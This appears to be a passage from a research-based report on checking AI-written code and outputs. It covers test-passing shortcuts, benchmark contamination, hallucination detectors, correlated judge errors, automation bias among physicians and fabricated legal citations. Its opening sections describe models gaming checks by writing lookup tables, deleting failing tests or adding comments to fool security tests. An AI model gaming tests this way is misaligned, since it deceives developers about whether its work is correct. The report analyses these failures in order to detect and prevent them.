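Training can encourage such shortcuts. If a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes the tests, the lookup table gets the same reward as a correct function. On a hard task, the model may find the table more often than a real solution, and training then makes tables more common. An instruction to make all the tests pass can have a similar effect without training, since deleting a failing test satisfies it literally. A developer who watches only the pass rate would see an improvement in either case.

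Kadam's review of 628 studies found that models trained against a single automated measure of code quality sometimes learned to write trivial code. It also found that some repairs passed a scanner's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers.

Hidden tests make lookup tables much harder to write, but the tests also have to check what the program does when it runs. Wu and colleagues found that many security tests in an existing collection searched the program's text instead of running it, so a model could sometimes pass by adding the right comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. They then pasted the correct repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when the program runs, and kept a task only if this version failed the new tests.

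An agent's own tests need checking too. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition in which the grader runs the agent's new tests on the original, faulty code. The tests must fail there, because tests that pass both before and after the repair haven't detected the fault.

### Asking for secure code

The cheapest safeguard against insecure code is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues ran four models again on all 450 tasks with one extra sentence, which asked for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. Everything else stayed the same, so this is a controlled comparison:

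| | Working code | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 64.4% → 41.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 65.8% → 49.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 67.3% → 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 55.6% → 51.3% |

The sentence reduced cases of working but insecure code by about 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though the smaller reduction may be due to chance. It broke little or no working code. Some of the researchers belong to the team that makes Qwen, and a Qwen model helped write the tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max ranked in the middle of the models tested.

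The reminder works best for weaknesses that a careful programmer can see in the code itself. With it, three of the models wrote working and secure code on about half of the tasks that involved memory errors or unsafe file paths, but they still failed nearly every task that involved exposing private information. Without a reminder, the six models together succeeded on 34% of the memory tasks and 0.7% of the private-information tasks. Deciding which data to withhold requires knowing who will use the program and what they should be allowed to see, which the model has to infer if the user doesn't explain it.

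Safer tools can help more than reminders. Many programs check the digital signature on a login token to make sure the token isn't forged. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested programs written for this task and found that 73% of the working Go programs and 71% of the working C programs were insecure because they accepted signature methods they should have refused. In Python, the figure was 4%. The usual Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted methods before it reads a token, so nearly every model named one. The study compared languages rather than two versions of one library, but a manual inspection of the programs supports this explanation.

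### Scanners and second opinions

A static scanner checks code without running it and flags patterns that resemble known weaknesses. It takes little time or money to run, but it misses insecure code that matches none of its rules. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test on code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people who inspected the code found it in 74%. Even if all of CodeQL's warnings were correct, it missed about three-quarters of the weaknesses. Another scanner found 79% of the weaknesses that people had labelled, so the miss rate depends heavily on the scanner and the code.

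An agent can also repair what the scanner flags and then scan again. Kadam tested this loop and nine other techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of calls to the model. The most important comparison was with best-of-*n*, a simple technique in which the model writes several programs and software keeps the one with the highest score, which takes the scanner's warnings into account.

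The scanner loop did better than best-of-*n* only at reducing scanner warnings. A language model that judged code quality rated the loop's programs lower for all four models. The loop also lowered correctness by up to 9.9 percentage points on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, even though it ran some tests. But the strongest models already solve nearly all of those problems and may have seen them in training. On contest problems published after the models' training, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. The evidence that fixing scanner warnings breaks working code is therefore mixed.

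Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on one open model, Gemma 4 31B. On the measure each was meant to improve, 51 appeared to do better than a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-*n* by more than the margin of error, which is about what chance would produce, and 22 did worse than best-of-*n*. Much of the reported benefit therefore seems to come from extra computation, which a developer could use for more attempts. Techniques meant to improve security reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

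A second model, rather than a scanner, can review the code. In Kadam's tests, best-of-*n* matched or beat a reviewing model in most comparisons. Wu and colleagues are more hopeful about reviews because different models wrote secure code on different tasks. At least one of their six models succeeded on 198 of the 450 tasks, while the best single model succeeded on 113.

But that comparison involved no review, and reaching 198 would require picking out the secure program every time. The models' errors also overlapped: all six failed on 252 tasks, compared with about 107 if their failures had been independent. Some overlap is expected because some tasks are harder than others, but a second model reviewing the code is still likely to miss many of the weaknesses that the first overlooked.

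Models can find real vulnerabilities in code that people wrote. While Cognition was preparing tasks for its benchmark, an agent found one in an open-source project. The company reported it to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative

For about two years, developers measured models' coding ability mainly with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the code from before the fix, and the grader runs hidden tests on the model's changes.

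METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. It mixed in human-written repairs that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

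The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the code, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

The tests were also too strict in places. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the 138, the tests required a particular solution. For example, one set of tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 19%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. In one case, the original repair had fixed three issues, but the description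 covered only one of them.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only a problem's identification number, the model reproduced the problem's description and the original repair. Claude Opus 4.5 could quote a comment from the repaired code word for word. On another problem, the hidden tests required a setting whose name GPT-5.2 recalled from a later version of the software.

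OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. By September, according to Kadam, the leading system had reached 97%, leaving 15 of the 500 problems unsolved. OpenAI had found serious faults in about 82 of the problems, so that system must have passed at least about 67 that were extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description alone. The most plausible explanation for much of this is that the system had memorized the original repairs. A high score is now weak evidence of how well a model would do on new code.

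### Code that is fit to merge

Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept a code change into the project. More than 20 experienced maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided the grading criteria into blockers, which a change must meet to be accepted, and lesser points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. The score for any other change is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

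In an example from Lu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. It used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocking requirement, so the change failed.

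The current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix it in both places. When the benchmark came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 49.1% in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November.

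At least 49.1% of Fable's changes must have cleared every blocker, and probably more, because changes that clear them all can still lose points for lesser faults. The score of 49.1% is therefore not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. The gap between 97% on SWE-bench Verified and 49% on FrontierCode reflects harder tasks as well as a stricter standard. METR's study isolates the effect of the standard better, because the tests and the maintainers judged the same changes.

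The stricter version of FrontierCode separates models that scored similarly on the previous one. Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 10 percentage points to 28. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. It also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

### Proving that code meets a specification

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, while tests check only particular ones. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small, well-tested program called a proof checker verifies every step.

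A specification for the temperature function might require the result to be at least as high as every temperature in the list. To prove this, one shows that after each step of the loop, `best` is at least as high as every temperature checked so far. This is true before the loop begins, because no temperatures have been checked. It stays true at each step, because the function replaces `best` whenever it finds a higher temperature. So it is still true when the loop ends, for lists of any length.

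The proof is correct, but it applies to the faulty version of the function. For −5, −2 and −8, that version returns 0, which meets the specification because no temperature in the list is higher than 0. The specification was incomplete because it didn't also require the result to be one of the temperatures in the list. With that requirement, the proof fails because the function starts from a 0 that may not be in the list. If the function starts from the first temperature instead, the proof succeeds for every list that isn't empty. The specification must deal with empty lists separately because they have no highest temperature.

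A checked proof therefore rules out every departure from the specification, including those no tester would have thought of, but not mistakes in the specification or harm that it leaves out. If nobody has written down which customer data a program must withhold, a program that reveals all of it can still have a valid proof. The models in Wu and colleagues' study almost never followed such unstated rules. A proof also depends on assumptions about the surrounding software and the machine.

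Some requirements, such as never reading outside the memory a program has reserved, apply to almost every program, so nobody has to write them again for each one. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study that applied formal verification, the general name for such methods, to 331,000 C programs written by nine models. The study used it as a very thorough scanner for flaws, rather than to guarantee that the code had none, and found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of the programs.

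AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Leading models can now write long machine-checked proofs, and a fabricated step does little harm because the checker rejects it and the model can try again. But proofs of programs have not become a routine safeguard. Kadam's classification of the signals that guide improvements to AI-written code includes compilers, tests, scanners and human reviewers, but has no separate category for proofs. Writing the specification remains difficult, and a model that drafts both the specification and the program may misunderstand the request the same way in both. A proof checker can't decide whether the specification describes what the user wanted, so a person has to read it, though it may be much shorter than the program.

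## Checking outputs before use, by machine and by people

Developers can test code by running it, but they need other ways to check a diagnosis or a legal brief. They compare a model's answers with one another, read signals inside the model or ask a second model. Many organisations also rely on a person to read the work before anyone acts on it.

### A check as a filter

Every check passes some wrong outputs and flags some good ones. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags.

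Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong ones and flags 10% of the good ones, so its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 10%:

| | Wrong | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Held back | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |

The error rate falls from 5% to about 1.2% (10 of 865). The price is 135 held-back outputs, 95 of which were fine.

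The same check produces a larger share of false alarms as the system improves. If only 5 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the check would catch 4 of them and also flag about 100 good ones. A reviewer would see about 25 false alarms for every real one, and might well stop reading the alarms carefully.

Most automatic checks produce a score, and the operator decides what score is bad enough to hold an output back. A stricter threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Discrimination, the measure introduced earlier for confidence scores, shows how favourable that trade-off can be. (Research papers usually call it AUROC.) The table below fixes the false-alarm rate at 10% and assumes that the scores of good and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width:

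| Discrimination | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs that pass, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 18% | 41 |
| 0.70 | 29% | 35 |
| 0.80 | 46% | 27 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 15 |

The check in the example would need a discrimination of about 0.93. The best detector described below scored 0.88, and most scored much lower.

### Asking the same question several times

A model's answers to a repeated question tend to vary more when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. Software can therefore submit a question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) grouped answers by meaning before measuring the variation, because "She was born in Warsaw" and "Warsaw was her birthplace" are the same answer. In a *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed this method, called semantic entropy, into a detector of fabrications.

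*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, implements the method in three steps. The software collects several sampled answers. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another then compares them, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

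Here *p* is a group's share of the total probability, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a model gives ten equally probable answers about someone's birthplace. If nine name Warsaw and one names Paris, the entropy is 0.33. If all ten name different cities, it is 2.30, and if all ten are identical, it is 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

How well this works depends on the questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports these discrimination scores for three small models:

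| | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

With a score of 0.69, the check would catch fewer than three in ten wrong answers if the operator tolerated 10% false alarms. *BEACON* (2026) reports a lower score for semantic entropy, 0.60, on its own benchmark. A related method, SelfCheckGPT, looks for contradictions between the main answer and the extra samples (*Does the Ranking Hold?*, 2026). An approximate version of it scored 0.58 on the same benchmark. BEACON's own detector combines 31 signals, including semantic entropy, and scored 0.82 in its best run.

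### Errors that every answer repeats

Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the answers mean the same thing, even if they are all wrong. If a model consistently names Sydney as the capital of Australia, asking it ten times will make the wrong answer look more reliable.

Models often repeat the same wrong answer on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers to each question per run. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its usual answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

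The model was wrong in 52% of all cases. An operator who kept only its high-agreement answers would have withheld 23% of all answers and lowered the error rate by four percentage points. The check reduced errors more for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its error rate was 42% overall and 28% where agreement was high.

Ding shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement, and so some of the apparent confidence, came from a tendency to pick options in certain positions in the list. Many of the errors also recurred for different people with different prompts. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried them.

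GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models get far more of these questions right. But greater consistency makes their remaining errors harder to catch this way. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are concentrated on particular questions, so its wrong answers would mostly pass the check.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to predict whether a statement is true or an answer is right. It can work from a single answer instead of ten, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

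Probes could in principle detect a repeated error if the model's activations differ from those behind a correct answer, but they haven't been clearly better overall. In the Llama 3.2 tests in the table above, neither probe beat semantic entropy on any of the three question sets. The better probe scored 0.81 on trivia and 0.64 on medical questions.

High probe scores can also be misleading. If a test's false answers are worded differently from its true ones, a probe can score well by detecting the wording. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared every score above 0.85 for one large model with a baseline that used only the text. It treats a lead of less than 0.05 over that baseline as a warning that the internal signal may add nothing, and it traces some of the high scores to how the tests were built.

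Probes may also learn signals that hold for one subject but not another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accepted. It scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on and 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets. At a 10% false alarm rate, these scores correspond roughly to catching half of the errors on the familiar kind of data and less than a quarter on the unfamiliar datasets.

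### A second model as judge

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's outputs. This needs no access to the internals of the model being graded, and the grading model can check an answer against a source or a list of requirements.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested such judges on a task close to checking a citation. Nine models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, which deliberately included many that people disagree about, the judges were right 64% to 72% of the time. The best judge reached 84% and 91% on two other sets. The automated judge in *HalluHard* reached 88% when judging whether a source supported a claim.

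A model that judges another model's answers tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge scored weaker models too high, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it shared the mistake. The inflation was larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges scored stronger models too low, because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. This is a problem for a developer whose newest model is better than any available judge.

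### Adding a second check

In the worked example, ten wrong outputs got past the check. Suppose the developer adds a second check with the same miss and false-alarm rates, and releases an output only if it passes both. If the two checks' misses are independent, the new check catches eight of the ten. If it misses the same outputs as the first, it catches none of them.

Gorbett and colleagues give the formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the wrong outputs, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

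share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

With both miss rates at 20%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*:

| Correlation between misses | Wrong outputs that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.39 | 5 |
| 1 (identical) | 10 |

The middle rows use measured correlations. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their mistakes on false claims. The average correlation for Kohli's nine judges was 0.39, though it covers mistakes of every kind. A typical second model would therefore catch about half of what the first one missed, rather than four-fifths.

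The second check also adds false alarms. If these are independent of the first check's false alarms, the number of good outputs held back rises from 95 to about 180. In the worst case, the two checks miss the same errors but raise different false alarms. The second check then removes only good outputs, which raises the error rate among the outputs that pass from 1.2% to 1.3%.

Choosing a judge from a different company helps less than one might expect. Using probes, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

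A second check's accuracy matters as well as its independence from the first. In the worked example, a second check with a 20% miss rate and a correlation of 0.36 would leave about five wrong outputs, while one with a 40% miss rate and a lower correlation of 0.26 would leave six or seven.

### How far models' errors overlap

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less able to catch each other's remaining mistakes.

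More judges don't solve the problem. Kohli converted the average correlation, *ρ*, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. On one set of items, the majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best judge was right more often than the majority.

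Unanimity was more informative, but when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Correlations between pairs of models can also give a false idea of how often a whole group fails. Consider three models that each get two of four questions wrong, in two different arrangements:

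| | Arrangement 1: wrong on | Arrangement 2: wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Questions 1 and 2 | Questions 1 and 2 |
| Model B | Questions 1 and 3 | Questions 1 and 3 |
| Model C | Questions 1 and 4 | Questions 2 and 3 |
| All three models | Question 1 | None |

In both arrangements, each pair of models fails together on exactly one question in four, as it would if their errors were independent. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in one arrangement and never in the other.

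Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. The rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models was about 2%. No vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy on these questions. The 5.2% estimate is uncertain because it rests on 17 questions, some of which could have faulty answer keys. All the models failed on 7.9% of the programming tasks that Chen graded by running the code.

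Software can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as one that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. If two models both judge both claims true, they must share an error. This check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written judgments, depending on the dataset. It can't expose the rest, because a model that judges the false claim true and the true claim false is still consistent.

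A different kind of check can work better than a review by a similar model. For example, looking up a citation in a court database doesn't depend on what any model has learned, so a model's error about a case can't make the lookup inaccurate.

### Physicians who saw wrong advice

A person should share fewer of a model's mistakes than another model would. That advantage disappears if the person simply accepts what the model wrote. People tend to follow automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them, which researchers call automation bias.

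*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

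Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

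These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups got sound advice. If the flawed advice affected only the other three cases, scores on those cases dropped by about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it could not show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

An experiment with breast X-rays shows how strong the effect can be. It didn't involve a language model, or any working AI. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

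| Radiologists' experience | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study's design probably exaggerates the problem, since few products get every case right at first and then get 30% wrong.

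### Citations, explanations and warnings

Showing sources should make it easier to reject a bad answer, but it can also make the answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a retrieval system built on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and could revise their own.

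When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who thought no source supported CORA's answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it did so in only 8 of 23. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, 77% of physicians switched to the right answer if they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% if they didn't. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign sources at random. Convincing wrong answers may also be the ones for which relevant-looking sources are easy to find.

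Explanations have produced mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its answer. Written reasoning gives the reader specific claims to check, which a highlighted patch on an image may not do.

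Warnings can help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

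The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because researchers planted the errors, and three other models could probably spot those more easily than errors that language models tend to make themselves.

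Many physicians in the earlier trial followed bad advice even though all of them had taken the course, so there is little reason to rely on training alone. The trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the problem.

### Invented cases in court

The physicians in these trials at least had to record their own diagnosis. Lawyers are supposed to check every case they cite, but court records show that many haven't.

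The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a document citing at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had invented those too, so the second check had the same fault as the original research. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. The judge objected less to the original mistake than to their failure as gatekeepers and their decision to "double down".

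Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains this database of court decisions dealing with AI-fabricated material. It grew from 1,455 cases in May 2026 to 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most cases involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

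The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, when Robert's article appeared. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully. The recent figures could still rise, because a case enters the database only after a court has dealt with it and Charlotin has found the decision.

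These totals are counts of incidents, so they don't give a failure rate, and nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers removed before filing. They do show that a duty to check doesn't guarantee that anyone checks. The problem also occurs outside courts. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, with nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation.

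Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to catch. The Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, offers software that checks citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. Hicks notes that this doesn't show whether a real case supports the argument. Checking that requires a careful reading, and checking whether a later court overturned the decision requires another kind of database. In tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped a client's good arguments, which only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice.

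### Whether people and AI do better together

Physicians often do better with AI than without it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they used the AI system CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. After seeing CORA's advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

But CORA was more accurate than the physicians it was helping. The study's counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%:

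| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

As a filter on CORA's answers, the physicians caught 31 of 92 errors and missed the other 61 (66%). They also ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (about 10%). This is worse than an ordinary false alarm, which only holds back a good output, because a wrong answer replaced a right one.

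At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time. This estimate is rough, because people would probably be more suspicious of a less reliable system. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what a physician knows about a real patient, and that knowledge may be the most useful thing a reviewer can add.

Randomised trials have found similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, even though GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* describes two later trials with better results. In one, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, from 2026, physicians improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. Neither trial found that physicians using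 AI reliably did better than the AI alone.

A better combination is possible, however. In Chanda and colleagues' data, the physician's initial answer and CORA's answer were both wrong in only 44 of the 736 decisions, so a team that always recognised the right answer when either had it would have scored 94%. The correlation between their errors was about 0.15, lower than the correlations between models above. The physicians brought independent knowledge but often couldn't tell when to trust it over the AI's answer. Checking CORA's sources didn't settle which answer was right either. When the two disagreed and the physician saw no support in the sources, CORA was still right twice as often as the physician.

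*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that how people work with the system may matter as much as the model's ability. If reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's, they at least keep their independent view, and disagreements show which cases need a closer look. This wouldn't catch the 44 cases in which both were wrong.

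## Agents that act over many steps, and limits on what they may do

The checks in the previous section apply to finished work. An agent may open files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times before anyone sees a result. It therefore has many more chances to go wrong, and some of its mistakes take effect immediately.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent must get every step of a task right, and each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*:

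| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to complete ten times as many steps with the same overall success rate. With a 99% success rate per step, it has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22.

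Agents succeed more often when they notice and repair their errors. A failed command usually returns an error message, and the agent can try something else. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs four out of five, its unrepaired error rate is 0.2% per step, and it completes a 100-step task about 82% of the time instead of 37%.

Agents do worse when one mistake leads to others. An agent compiling a sales report might read euros as dollars in the third step. Even if it then added up, charted and summarised the figures correctly, every number in the report would be wrong.

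A mistake can also make new mistakes more likely, because the model works out each step from a record of its earlier steps, including any mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a plan and all the facts they needed, so that the models only had to carry out the steps, and planted errors in the record. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

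The order of an agent's actions is also hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeating a task chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in different orders. The order can determine whether an agent does harm. If it deletes old files before backing them up, instead of after, it may have nothing left to back up.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways. The first, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. The second, pass^*k*, is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task on which each run succeeds with probability *p*:

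pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task. A researcher can estimate the figures for *k* = 3 by looking at all ten possible groups of three runs. Four groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. All ten contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 100%.

The gap between the share of tasks an agent completes at least once and the share it completes every time depends on whether it fails the same tasks on each run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from GPT-5, a 2025 model. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore succeeded at least once on about 67% of the tasks and every time on about 33%. METR normally runs each task six times. If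 GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on each task, it would have succeeded at least once in six runs on 98% of them and every time on only 2%.

Which figure matters depends on whether someone can easily check that the agent succeeded. A mathematician with a proof checker can run an agent six times and keep any proof that passes, so one success is enough. A company whose agent issues refunds has no such check and needs the agent to be right every time.

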